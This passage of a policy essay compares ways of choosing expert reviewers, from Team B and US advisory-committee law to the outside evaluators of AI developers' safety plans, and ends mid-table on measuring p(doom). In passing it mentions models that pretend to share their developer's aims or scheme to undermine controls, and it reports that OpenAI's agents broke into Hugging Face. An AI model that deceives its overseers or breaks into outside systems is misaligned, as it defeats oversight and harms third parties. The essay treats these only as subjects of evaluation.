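A panel of members without strong commitments works more like a jury, hearing the opposing camps as witnesses. Such members can be hard to find, because most people who know a disputed subject well have a view on it. Those who seem uncommitted may come from neighbouring fields and need time to learn the subject, and some will have firm opinions they have never published. Outsiders can also have strong commitments, as the choice of Pipes showed.

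### Does equal representation inflate fringe views?

Critics say that giving each side equal numbers makes a fringe view look respectable. If 95 percent of experts agree and the other 5 percent get half the seats, the public may conclude that the field is evenly split. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested a similar effect in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). He showed people how many economists agreed or disagreed with various statements, and also gave some of them a comment from one economist on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing issues on which economists largely agreed from issues on which they were divided, even though they had seen the numbers.

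Defenders of equal numbers can reply that a panel has much more time than a newspaper reader to examine a weak view. Over several months, those who hold the view have to defend it to people who know the evidence, and the panel can explain in its report why it failed. Minorities are also sometimes right, and a lone dissenter among nine may struggle to be heard.

This is a good reason to give each camp a fair chance to argue, but not to give each the same number of votes. A panel can hear the camps on equal terms and still report how many experts hold each view. The case for equal seats weakens as the evidence gets stronger. In 1976 nobody could settle what Soviet leaders wanted, so there was little basis for calling either side a fringe. But a panel split evenly on whether the measles vaccine prevents measles would misinform people.

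### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, partly because of a council that had advised the White House budget office. Judge Kayatta (2020), in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler*, recounts that the council consisted entirely of business officials from the major industries, with no members from consumer groups, labour or small business. Under the Act, a committee must be "fairly balanced", judged by both its members' opinions and the work it has to do. The Act also requires safeguards against inappropriate influence by special interests or by the official who appoints the committee. Meetings are normally open to the public. About 1,000 such committees exist in any given year, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act* by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies government procedure.

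The Act was four years old when Team B met, but it exempts any committee that the CIA sets up or uses, so nobody had a duty under it to balance the panel. A panel that reads secret data can't hold open meetings, but secrecy doesn't justify one-sided membership. Congress could have exempted the CIA from the open-meetings rule while still requiring it to balance its panels.

Where the Act does apply, courts have struggled with the phrase "fairly balanced". In a 1989 case about a food safety committee, Judge Laurence Silberman argued that the possible points of view on any issue were "virtually infinite", so choosing among them was a political decision, not one for judges. The other two judges thought courts could review the question. Judge Smith (2008), in *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade*, took Silberman's side in a dispute over trade committees that had no members from public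 health. He found nothing in the Act or the trade law that would let a court tell whether adding such a member would produce the proper balance. But he limited his ruling to those committees and left open whether courts could review others.

Other appeal courts have been more willing to intervene. In 2004 one intervened over councils that advise on the use of public land, where regulations specified what kinds of people should be members. In 2020 Kayatta held that courts could enforce "at least the outer boundaries" of fair balance. For example, he would expect a court to be able to review an agency's announced policy of appointing only people paid by a business it regulated. According to Courthouse News, he also wrote that fairness and balance were "not foreign to courts".

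These rulings conflict less than they seem to. Judges find it hard to say what the right mix of members is, but they can check whether an agency followed a mix already specified, and they can recognise an extreme imbalance.

Judges also consider what a committee is for. In 1983 an appeal court upheld the membership of a committee that President Ronald Reagan had set up to look for savings in federal programmes. Anti-hunger groups had objected to it, but the courts found no unlawful imbalance because the committee's purpose was to apply business leaders' expertise. Considering purpose is reasonable, since a committee on bridge safety needs engineers, but it also lets officials get round the rule by giving a panel a one-sided job. If the Act had applied to Team B, the government could have argued that the panel's one-sided mandate called for people who already believed in a greater Soviet threat.

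The case that Kayatta decided shows how a rule against conflicts of interest can tilt a panel, even if it applies equally to everyone, when one camp is much more likely to have the forbidden tie. In 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) barred scientists who held its research grants from its advisory committees, saying the money could compromise their independence or appear to. Until then, the agency had not treated such a grant as a financial conflict. The ban did not cover grants to state, tribal or local governments, and it did not exclude scientists who worked for industry. The plaintiffs alleged that it disqualified thousands of university and non-profit researchers, and that the number of scientists with industry ties on the EPA's main science board had tripled. Kayatta's court ruled that judges could review the ban but did not decide whether it was lawful.

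### The National Academies

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private non-profit bodies that advise the US government, mostly through committees of volunteer experts. After a court held that the Federal Advisory Committee Act covered these committees, Congress gave the Academies their own version of the rules in 1997.

The Academies treat conflict of interest and bias differently. Their policy defines a conflict of interest as a financial or other interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give anyone an unfair competitive advantage. A person with a conflict relevant to the study cannot serve unless the Academies decide the conflict is unavoidable and disclose it publicly. The policy defines bias as a view someone holds for intellectual reasons or through close association with a group, and bias does not normally disqualify anyone. The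 Academies may even want members with strong views, as long as other members lean the other way, but they can turn down anyone too committed to consider contrary evidence.

They draw this distinction because a committee can usually find an expert who has no money at stake, but would lose many of the people who know the subject best if it excluded everyone with an opinion. Under this policy, most members of Team B could probably have served, but only alongside people who disagreed with them.

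The Academies must also publish the names and short biographies of the people they propose to appoint, and let the public comment. They allow 20 days for comments, normally before the appointments become final, so outsiders can point out a missing viewpoint or an undisclosed tie while the membership is still easy to change. But the Academies decide what to do about the comments, and they can still make a bad appointment after outsiders object to it.

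It also depends on how much the biographies disclose. In *Conflicts of Interest among Committee Members in the National Academies' Genetically Engineered Crop Study* (2017), Krimsky and Schwab concluded that six of the committee's 20 members had financial conflicts that its report had not disclosed. The Academies replied that every member had complied with their policy, and that Krimsky and Schwab had substituted their own definition of a conflict. Both sides may have been right by their own definitions, which suggests that an organisation should publish its definition, and the facts to which it applied that definition, before the panel starts work.

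### Nomination by opposing parties

In 1995 US intelligence agencies estimated that no country besides the major declared nuclear powers would acquire, within 15 years, a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states. Republicans in Congress thought the estimate was complacent, and Congress responded by creating a nine-member commission on the missile threat. Its chairman, Donald Rumsfeld, had been Ford's Defense Secretary during the Team B exercise.

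The Director of Central Intelligence formally appointed the members, but the law required him to consult the leaders of Congress. The Republican Speaker of the House and the Republican majority leader of the Senate each had a say in filling three seats, and the Democratic minority leaders shared the other three. The nominations therefore favoured Republicans by six to three.

The commission still had a wider range of opinion than Team B. Paul Wolfowitz, who had been on Team B, served alongside Richard Garwin, a physicist and prominent critic of missile defence, and Lee Butler, a retired general who had called for the abolition of nuclear weapons. James Woolsey, President Bill Clinton's first CIA director, was also a member.

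All nine signed the report in July 1998. They concluded that North Korea and Iran could each inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. They added that the United States might not know about the decision for several of those years. Six weeks later, North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. The third stage failed, but the launch surprised many analysts and made the commission look prescient.

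Its later record is less impressive. North Korea first successfully tested an intercontinental-range missile in 2017, and Iran still had not tested one 20 years after the report. No hostile country acquired one by 2010, so the 1995 estimate that had annoyed Congress was right about the period it covered.

Strictly speaking, these facts do not refute the commission. It estimated how fast a country could move after deciding to, and nobody outside those governments knew when, or whether, they had decided. The finding was therefore very hard to check, and it was easy to read as a forecast. Garwin stood by the report but objected when politicians used it to argue for missile defence, which the commission had not assessed.

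The commission's unanimity was better evidence than Team B's because its members had started further apart. But they agreed about what was possible, and people can agree that something is possible while disagreeing widely about how likely it is. If Congress had also asked each member how likely North Korea and Iran were to have such missiles by 2003 or 2010, it would have learned how much the members agreed and could have checked their answers later.

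### Striking and ranking names

Arbitration is a private alternative to a court, and the two sides often help to choose the arbitrator. In one common method, both sides receive the same list of names, and each strikes out the candidates it finds least acceptable and ranks the rest. The remaining candidate with the best combined ranking gets the job. Neither side can appoint its favourite without the other's consent, and candidates whom either side considers hostile tend to be eliminated. The method therefore favours candidates who have no strong commitments or whose commitments the other side has not noticed.

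In *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2014) showed that this method can go wrong when both sides act strategically. Suppose there are five candidates and each side may strike two. One side ranks them A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, and the other ranks them B, A, C, D, E.

1. If both sides strike the candidates they like least, D and E drop out and the job goes to A or B. Both sides should be fairly happy with that.
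2. But each side may expect the other to strike D and E anyway, and use its own strikes against its favourite's rivals.
3. The first side then strikes B and C, while the other strikes A and C.
4. Only D and E remain, so D gets the job, although both sides preferred three other people.

De Clippel and colleagues proposed shortlisting, in which one side picks three of the five names and the other chooses one of the three. In this example, the first side would offer A, D and E, and the other would choose A. Whatever the rankings, each side can guarantee itself at least its third choice. Going first may be an advantage, but a coin toss can decide which side goes first. In laboratory experiments, the strike-and-rank method had the problems that the theory predicted, and shortlisting produced better results.

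The method fills one seat at a time and assumes exactly two sides, so a panel of nine would need several rounds and some way to handle a third camp. It also works properly only if both sides know the candidates. Egan, Matvos and Seru studied disputes between American investors and their brokers in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (2018). Both sides received the same randomly generated list of arbitrators and had equal rights to strike names, but the brokerage firms knew much more about how each arbitrator tended to rule. Industry-friendly arbitrators were about 40 percent more likely to be selected than consumer-friendly ones.

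### Drawing lots within groups

A lottery prevents anyone from picking the most extreme or most pliable member of a camp. But drawing all the names from one pool can easily leave out a small camp. In the earlier example, if the pool were large, the 10 percent who think the danger is much smaller would get none of the nine seats about 39 percent of the time (0.9 to the ninth power).

Organisers can avoid this by sorting qualified candidates into groups and drawing a fixed number from each at random. They could draw three names from each of three camps, or draw two, six and one in proportion to the camps' sizes. They would still have to decide which split is fair and how to classify somebody whose views fit no group. The result also depends on who is in the pool. For example, the US appeal courts assign judges to cases almost at random, but presidents choose the judges.

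The organisers could combine these methods by publishing a list of qualified candidates, letting each side strike a few, and drawing lots among the rest within each group. An official who wanted to stack the panel would then have to bias the list itself, which outsiders could see and challenge.

### The climate working group

In 2025 the US Energy Department appointed a panel much as the organisers of Team B had, but this time the Act applied. Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five people to review the science of climate change. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* describes them as known for their scepticism about climate science, and says the Climate Working Group was created in March. The department kept the group secret at first. The group's job was to provide a "balanced" view by challenging the scientific consensus. In May it sent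 its report to the EPA, which was preparing to withdraw its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the basis for federal limits on emissions. Critics alleged that the EPA used the report to justify withdrawing the finding.

Wright wrote in the report's foreword that he chose the five for their rigour and honesty and did not control their conclusions. His defenders could also argue, as Moynihan did for Team B, that the established view already had plenty of reviewers and needed a challenge. On this argument, balance is judged across the whole public debate, and a one-sided panel adds the missing side. That can justify commissioning a dissenting paper and labelling it as one, but it is a much weaker reason for an agency to treat the paper as an assessment of the science.

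Dozens of independent scientists published a joint rebuttal saying that the report was full of errors and misrepresented climate science (NPR, 2025). Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued on 12 August. Wright disbanded the group that wrote the report on 3 September.

The government at first defended the panel in court, but by December it had stopped contesting the claim that it had broken the law. Judge William Young then ordered the department to hand over the group's records (Clark 2025, *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*). On 30 January 2026 he ruled that the group had been an advisory committee under the Act. He rejected the department's argument that the group had merely "assembled to exchange facts or information", which would have exempted it. The journalist Lisa Friedman reported that the department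 had not denied that it failed to hold open meetings or assemble a balance of viewpoints, and that Young considered these violations "established as a matter of law".

The department did not argue the point, so Young did not have to decide what a fairly balanced climate panel would look like. The practical effect of his judgment was also limited. It came eight months after the group delivered its report and almost five months after the group ceased to exist. Young was satisfied that releasing the records had remedied the plaintiffs' lack of information, and he dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the Act. His judgment is the latest entry in the docket kept by the Climate Litigation Database.

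### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends which vaccines Americans should receive and when, and its recommendations affect what insurers must cover. On 9 June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members. He announced the first replacements two days later and added others over the next eight months.

Kennedy accused the old committee of conflicts of interest and said he was putting public trust above "any specific pro- or anti-vaccine agenda" (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, *CDC clears path for 2nd vaccine advisory panel overhaul*). The government argued in court that the new members all had advanced degrees and came from a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups, which sued, said that most of the new members lacked the necessary expertise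 and shared Kennedy's anti-vaccine views.

The new committee voted to stop routinely recommending COVID-19 vaccines. In December it voted 8 to 3 to leave the hepatitis B vaccine to individual choice for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus. The three dissents show that the members did not all think alike.

On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, found that the new committee probably broke the Act. The ruling was preliminary, made before a full hearing. He relied mainly on the committee's own documents. Its charter required members to have expertise in vaccines or immunisation, but he counted at most six of the fifteen with meaningful experience. He included two of those six without examining their experience, because Kennedy had appointed them after the plaintiffs filed their motion. He thought the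 others might be experts in fields such as psychiatry or emergency medicine, but did not represent points of view within "the relevant expert community".

Murphy also compared how Kennedy chose the members with the usual procedure, which normally took about two years and included a wide call for candidates, letters of recommendation, checks for conflicts and a review by a steering committee. Kennedy's first appointments took at most four months, since he had been in office no longer than that. The government gave no reason for abandoning the usual procedure, and Murphy treated this as strong evidence that the result was unbalanced.

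Murphy's ruling did not settle how varied the members' opinions have to be. He decided the case on expertise and procedure, and did not rule on the plaintiffs' claim of undue influence. A committee of fifteen leading vaccine researchers who all shared Kennedy's doubts would have passed his test of expertise. A court would then have had to decide how varied their opinions needed to be, which Silberman thought judges could not do.

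Written standards made the case much easier to decide, but the government can change them. When Kennedy chose the new members, federal regulations required advisory committees to have a plan for balancing their membership. The government removed that requirement in December 2025, although ACIP's existing plan remained in place. In April 2026 it renewed the committee's charter with several changes, and according to a notice that month, the secretary could select the members, including the chair and vice chair. Earlier secretaries could also appoint members, but they usually chose them from nominations by scientific and medical organisations.

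Murphy suspended 13 appointments, the committee's votes and a separate government decision that had cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11. He found fault with the qualifications of nine members, but suspended the other four too because he thought the problem lay in the committee as a whole and in how Kennedy had chosen it. The government appealed only the suspension of the appointments. It had argued that a court should suspend no more members than necessary to restore the balance, and in June it was only partly accurate when it described the ruling as a "member-by-member review" in its *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026).

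The appeal judges seemed uneasy about this at a hearing on 6 October. Chief Judge David Barron said that Murphy had not explained in his order why the law allowed him to block the appointees, and that it was hard to know what harm he had meant to prevent (Raymond 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The plaintiffs' lawyer said the order protected public health.

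The committee had not met since Murphy's ruling. It had cancelled two meetings and was likely to cancel a third later that month. It no longer had enough members to issue recommendations, and the government said it could not easily appoint more because a court might block them too. Murphy had stopped an unbalanced committee from voting, but the Act has no provision for replacing it with a balanced one.

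## Who chooses the reviewers of AI safety plans today?

In most cases, AI developers choose who reviews their safety plans. Anthropic and OpenAI each picked the organisations that now review their work, and governments that want outside review have mostly left the choice of reviewer to the companies. The EU, the UN and a group of governments do choose experts on AI risk themselves, but those experts assess the technology in general, not one company's plan. Some critics think the companies' reviewers worry too much about catastrophe, and others think the reviewers are too close to the industry.

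### Anthropic and METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, began doing so in October. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members.

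Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence. Evaluators need to know how to test the most advanced models and how such tests can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The criteria don't cover prior beliefs about AI risk, so somebody convinced that AI will cause a catastrophe and somebody convinced that it won't could both meet them.

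Over the previous year, METR had worked on several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which describe the dangers the company's models pose. That experience should make METR's staff quicker to spot a weak argument, but it also means Anthropic had a good idea of how they think before it invited them in.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Accenture brings in people from outside the small world of AI safety research, but in December 2025 it announced a large partnership with Anthropic to sell and install Anthropic's products. Accenture is too large to depend much on one supplier, so it may well satisfy Anthropic's test of independence, but it still has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

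Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that bank supervisors work for the government, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges was writing a month before METR's team started, but the objection still applies. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner, but no regulator appointed METR, so none can insist that it stay. Anthropic would lose public trust if it removed the evaluators after promising to admit them, and for now that is their main protection.

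### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas for outside safety assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow, before it announced who the assessors would be (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A company that sets the questions has some control over the answers even if it chooses impartial assessors, much as Team B's mandate pushed the team towards one conclusion.

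On 16 November OpenAI announced its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that investigates how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that studies models' inner workings.

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must review and approve each Transluce staff member before the work begins, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. All three are sensible grounds for rejecting someone, but the CIA had a similar veto over Team B's members and once used it without giving a reason. If OpenAI rejected a sharp critic on grounds of confidentiality, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that was the real reason. Transluce could presumably appeal, since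 disputes about the conditions of its work can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

OpenAI will seldom need to remove an assessor, because the appointments are short. Transluce's lasts six weeks from early December. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at the company. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. Both intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce could therefore lose that assessment if OpenAI dislikes its work during the pilot, whether or not this risk affects what its staff write.

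Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, thought OpenAI had chosen its assessors well. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), he called them credible partners but thought the programme fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

The four organisations will study different questions. Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. The two subjects overlap, but if one team is too lenient or too harsh, the other may not study the same evidence closely enough to notice.

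### The evaluators' own standards

The evaluators have also proposed rules for companies that choose them. Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which called on companies to use evaluators that no AI developer owns or governs, that have no other significant business with the developer, and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find. Accenture would probably fail the second condition.

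The signatories also asked companies to "incorporate differing viewpoints", partly by embedding several organisations, and to let evaluators report where they disagree with each other. This comes close to a rule requiring balanced panels, but no company has to follow it. It would work only if the organisations really differ, because reviewers who share training, colleagues and funders are likely to share mistakes.

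The forum's older standard, AEF-1, published in December 2025, covers conflicts of interest. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in its checklist:

- It asks whether an evaluator works for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It doesn't ask about a job the evaluator has just left, a finished consulting contract or a pending job offer.
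- A competitor's stake in the evaluating organisation has to be disclosed, but the competitor may still control that organisation.
- It can't deal with an evaluator's hope that the developer will invite it back.

Bak-Coleman gave examples of the first two. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. That answer was correct, and Bak-Coleman's complaint is that the question was too narrow. METR deserves some credit, because he took the example from its own disclosures. Scientific journals usually ask about a wider range of interests. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, for instance, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

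The second example is Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI and received an investment from OpenAI's rival Anthropic in April 2025. Bak-Coleman doesn't say that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and Anthropic may have sold its stake since. If it still holds the stake, the conflict would tend to make Goodfire harder on OpenAI. When American heart specialists write clinical guidelines, they let a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations concerned.

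### What governments require

In the United States, the main federal commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House whose promises included bringing in outside auditors or evaluators. In early December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance by 31 January 2027. But they set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

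The accord does not define a qualified auditor, independence or a conflict of interest. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the safety controls under review, or agree on a scope too narrow to include the worst risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but she is right about what is missing. The accord's terms would allow a company to appoint a panel as one-sided as Team B, in either direction.

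The industry may write the missing definitions itself. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and leader of the government's task force on the accord, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require outside review, so a developer that used no outside evaluators could say so and still comply. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported in October that California and dozens of countries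 want to make audits mandatory.

The European Union has gone further in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the chapter on safety and security agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most powerful models. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer looked early for suitable evaluators and couldn't appoint any. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. An open call would let candidates the developer doesn't know apply, but the developer still chooses among them.

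The AI Act itself gives the European Commission the stronger power to evaluate a general-purpose model on its own authority. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work, and the developer has no say in who they are.

### The reverse of 1976

In 1976 critics of the official estimates proposed the Team B review and helped shape its membership. An AI developer usually picks its own reviewers, so the expected bias is in favor of the plan under review rather than against it. A company with a model to release has billions of dollars at stake in whether reviewers find the model safe enough.

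A developer or its critics can bias a review even if they choose only honest reviewers. Suppose five reviewers would estimate a risk with no shared bias, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. If a developer knew in advance who would give the lowest estimate and appointed that person, the estimate would be too low by 1.16s on average, and critics who appointed the person with the highest estimate would get one that was too high by the same amount. With ten candidates the average error grows to 1.54s, so a larger pool makes the bias worse when the selector is partisan. In practice, a developer can only guess a reviewer's verdict from past work, so the effect should be smaller.

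Companies also have a reason to choose demanding reviewers. Approval from a panel that would approve anything does little to convince regulators, customers or insurers that a company's safety plan is sound. This reason is strongest when outsiders know the reviewers' records, and much weaker when the company only wants to meet a deadline for hiring an auditor.

### Panels that public bodies appoint

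Three public bodies or projects choose experts on AI risk without leaving the choice to developers.

| Body | Size | Who chooses | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel of independent experts | Up to 60 | European Commission, after an open call | Relevant expertise, independence from AI providers, balance of gender and geography |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 | UN Secretary-General recommends after an open call, General Assembly appoints | No more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, no UN employees, disclosure of conflicts |
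| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts for the 2026 edition | UK government appointed the chair, governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel | One nominee from each government or organisation on the advisory panel |

The EU panel advises the officials who enforce the AI Act and can alert them to a model that seems to pose a serious risk across the EU. Its members serve for two years and can be reappointed. The Commission could also choose experts from the panel if it decides to evaluate a model itself, so this panel is the most likely to review a particular company.

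The UN panel summarises research for governments. Its members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list of 40 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Voting on a complete list gives governments a say without letting any one of them remove a name.

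The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which began after an AI safety summit in Britain in 2023. He has warned publicly about catastrophic risks from AI, so a sceptic might suspect the report of leaning toward his view. Its advisory panel has members from more than 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The governments' nominees comment on the drafts but do not control the text.

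All three arrangements give AI companies less influence over the choice of members than the companies' own schemes do. But the EU and UN rules, which cover nationality, gender, expertise and outside ties, don't require a range of opinion about the danger. Sixty experts from 27 countries could still share a view, as the generals, diplomats and professors on Team B did. The EU's ban on ties to AI providers could also tilt its panel if academics and people in the industry generally differ in how worried they are. The US Environmental Protection Agency's ban on its own grant-holders had a similar weakness.

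### Too worried, or too close to the companies?

Much of the argument is about effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to work out how to do the most good. Its donors have paid for a large share of the research on catastrophic risks from AI. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported that unnamed critics had singled out evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to the movement and to the companies they would be policing. Curi added that some White House officials and AI executives see existing evaluators as too closely tied to the leading companies.

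The evidence was mostly about personal connections. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators of the incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended, and METR says it takes no funding from the leading developers. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked for the developers are well suited to judging what the models can do.

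That last reply is right about skill, since few people outside the leading companies have trained a model of this size. This is a good reason to include people with that experience on a review team, but a poor reason to draw the whole team from the same circle.

A few days before he criticised AEF-1, Bak-Coleman (2026) made the broader case in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He traced the links among AI companies, charities connected to effective altruism and the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations. He found that wealthy donors invest in AI companies and fund charities, that the charities pay for evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is the chief executive of Guidelight, who had earlier advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and run the AI programme at a charity linked to effective altruism. He acknowledged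 exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. He asked whether the public would trust an evaluator of oil companies that had similar links to BP and Shell.

Bak-Coleman has a leaning of his own, since he dismissed the idea that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank claims". By the standard Pipes wanted for Team B, that leaning doesn't make his map of the links wrong.

Gyges made the financial charge against METR in more detail. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models for research, which could be worth millions of dollars. Its recent funding included 10 million dollars from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.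 Gyges suspected that Coefficient Giving had always meant the money for METR, but admitted having no proof. Gyges also quoted METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

These ties give METR an opportunity for bias but don't show that its verdicts are biased. Neither Bak-Coleman nor Gyges compared those verdicts with the verdicts of evaluators who have no such ties, and the comparison would be hard to make while so few others have similar access. The direction of any bias is also unclear, since METR should exaggerate the danger if its ties to effective altruism matter most and play it down if its ties to Anthropic do. Someone could be under both pressures at once, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

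The two complaints are easier to handle separately. A pending job offer or a funder's shares in the company is a conflict of interest, while a belief that AI may cause a catastrophe is a leaning. The National Academies would balance leanings on a panel rather than exclude people for them. Anthropic's published criteria and AEF-1 cover only conflicts of interest. Excluding everyone with a financial tie could still leave a panel of people who all expect the worst, or who all expect little to happen.

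Other critics worry about the industry's power to judge itself. The journalist Zachary Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the White House's terms to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Henry Papadatos, who heads the advocacy group SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' voluntary steps were good, but that relying only on their goodwill was not enough. The evidence for this concern is that each company hires its own auditor, a committee of its own board reviews compliance, and industry leaders may write the common standards.

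In reply, a White House official told Curi that the companies know the technology best and have every right and ability to hold back their models if they think the situation is so dire. That is true, and OpenAI and Anthropic invited evaluators in before any American law required it. But the official's point about expertise doesn't address the critics' concern about incentives, because a company that understands a danger well can still prefer a reviewer who thinks it is small.

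## How can a reviewer's leaning on AI risk be measured?

No single measure reliably shows how a reviewer leans on AI risk. A selector can ask candidates for their probability of catastrophe, ask them narrower questions, look at their publications and work history, or check their past forecasts. Each method misses something, and the candidate or the selector can manipulate most of them.

Without a measure of reviewers' leanings, a selector can call any panel balanced. Team B showed that a mix of professions is no substitute for such a measure. If the selector publishes the questions and the candidates' answers, outsiders can at least check the claim of balance. At present they seldom have anything to check it against. Ezra Karger is research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters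 and experts think about existential risks*, he said it was very hard to find people in policy debates about these risks who state their starting belief.

### Stated probabilities

The usual measure is a person's estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, known in the field as p(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates from 0 for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, through about 50 percent for Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, to almost 100 percent for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. These estimates are enough to place LeCun and Yudkowsky at opposite ends of a panel, but they are much less useful for comparing people whose numbers are closer together, because those people may have answered different questions. "Doom" can mean human extinction, a permanent loss of human power or the collapse of civilisation, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that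 there is no standard method for estimating the probability.

The form of the question can also change the answer greatly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2 percent. It then showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked them to give the chance as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. Experts with settled views are probably harder to sway, but the institute did not run the same comparison on them.

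Two experts who answer the same question may still mean different things by a probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, compares the problem to a die with three visible sides, one marked with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6, and someone judging only by the visible sides would say 1/3. Lohn suggests dividing an expert's view into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. The expert's stated probability is then C/(C + N).

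| | C | N | Ignorance | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who sounds sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Expert who sounds alarmed | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

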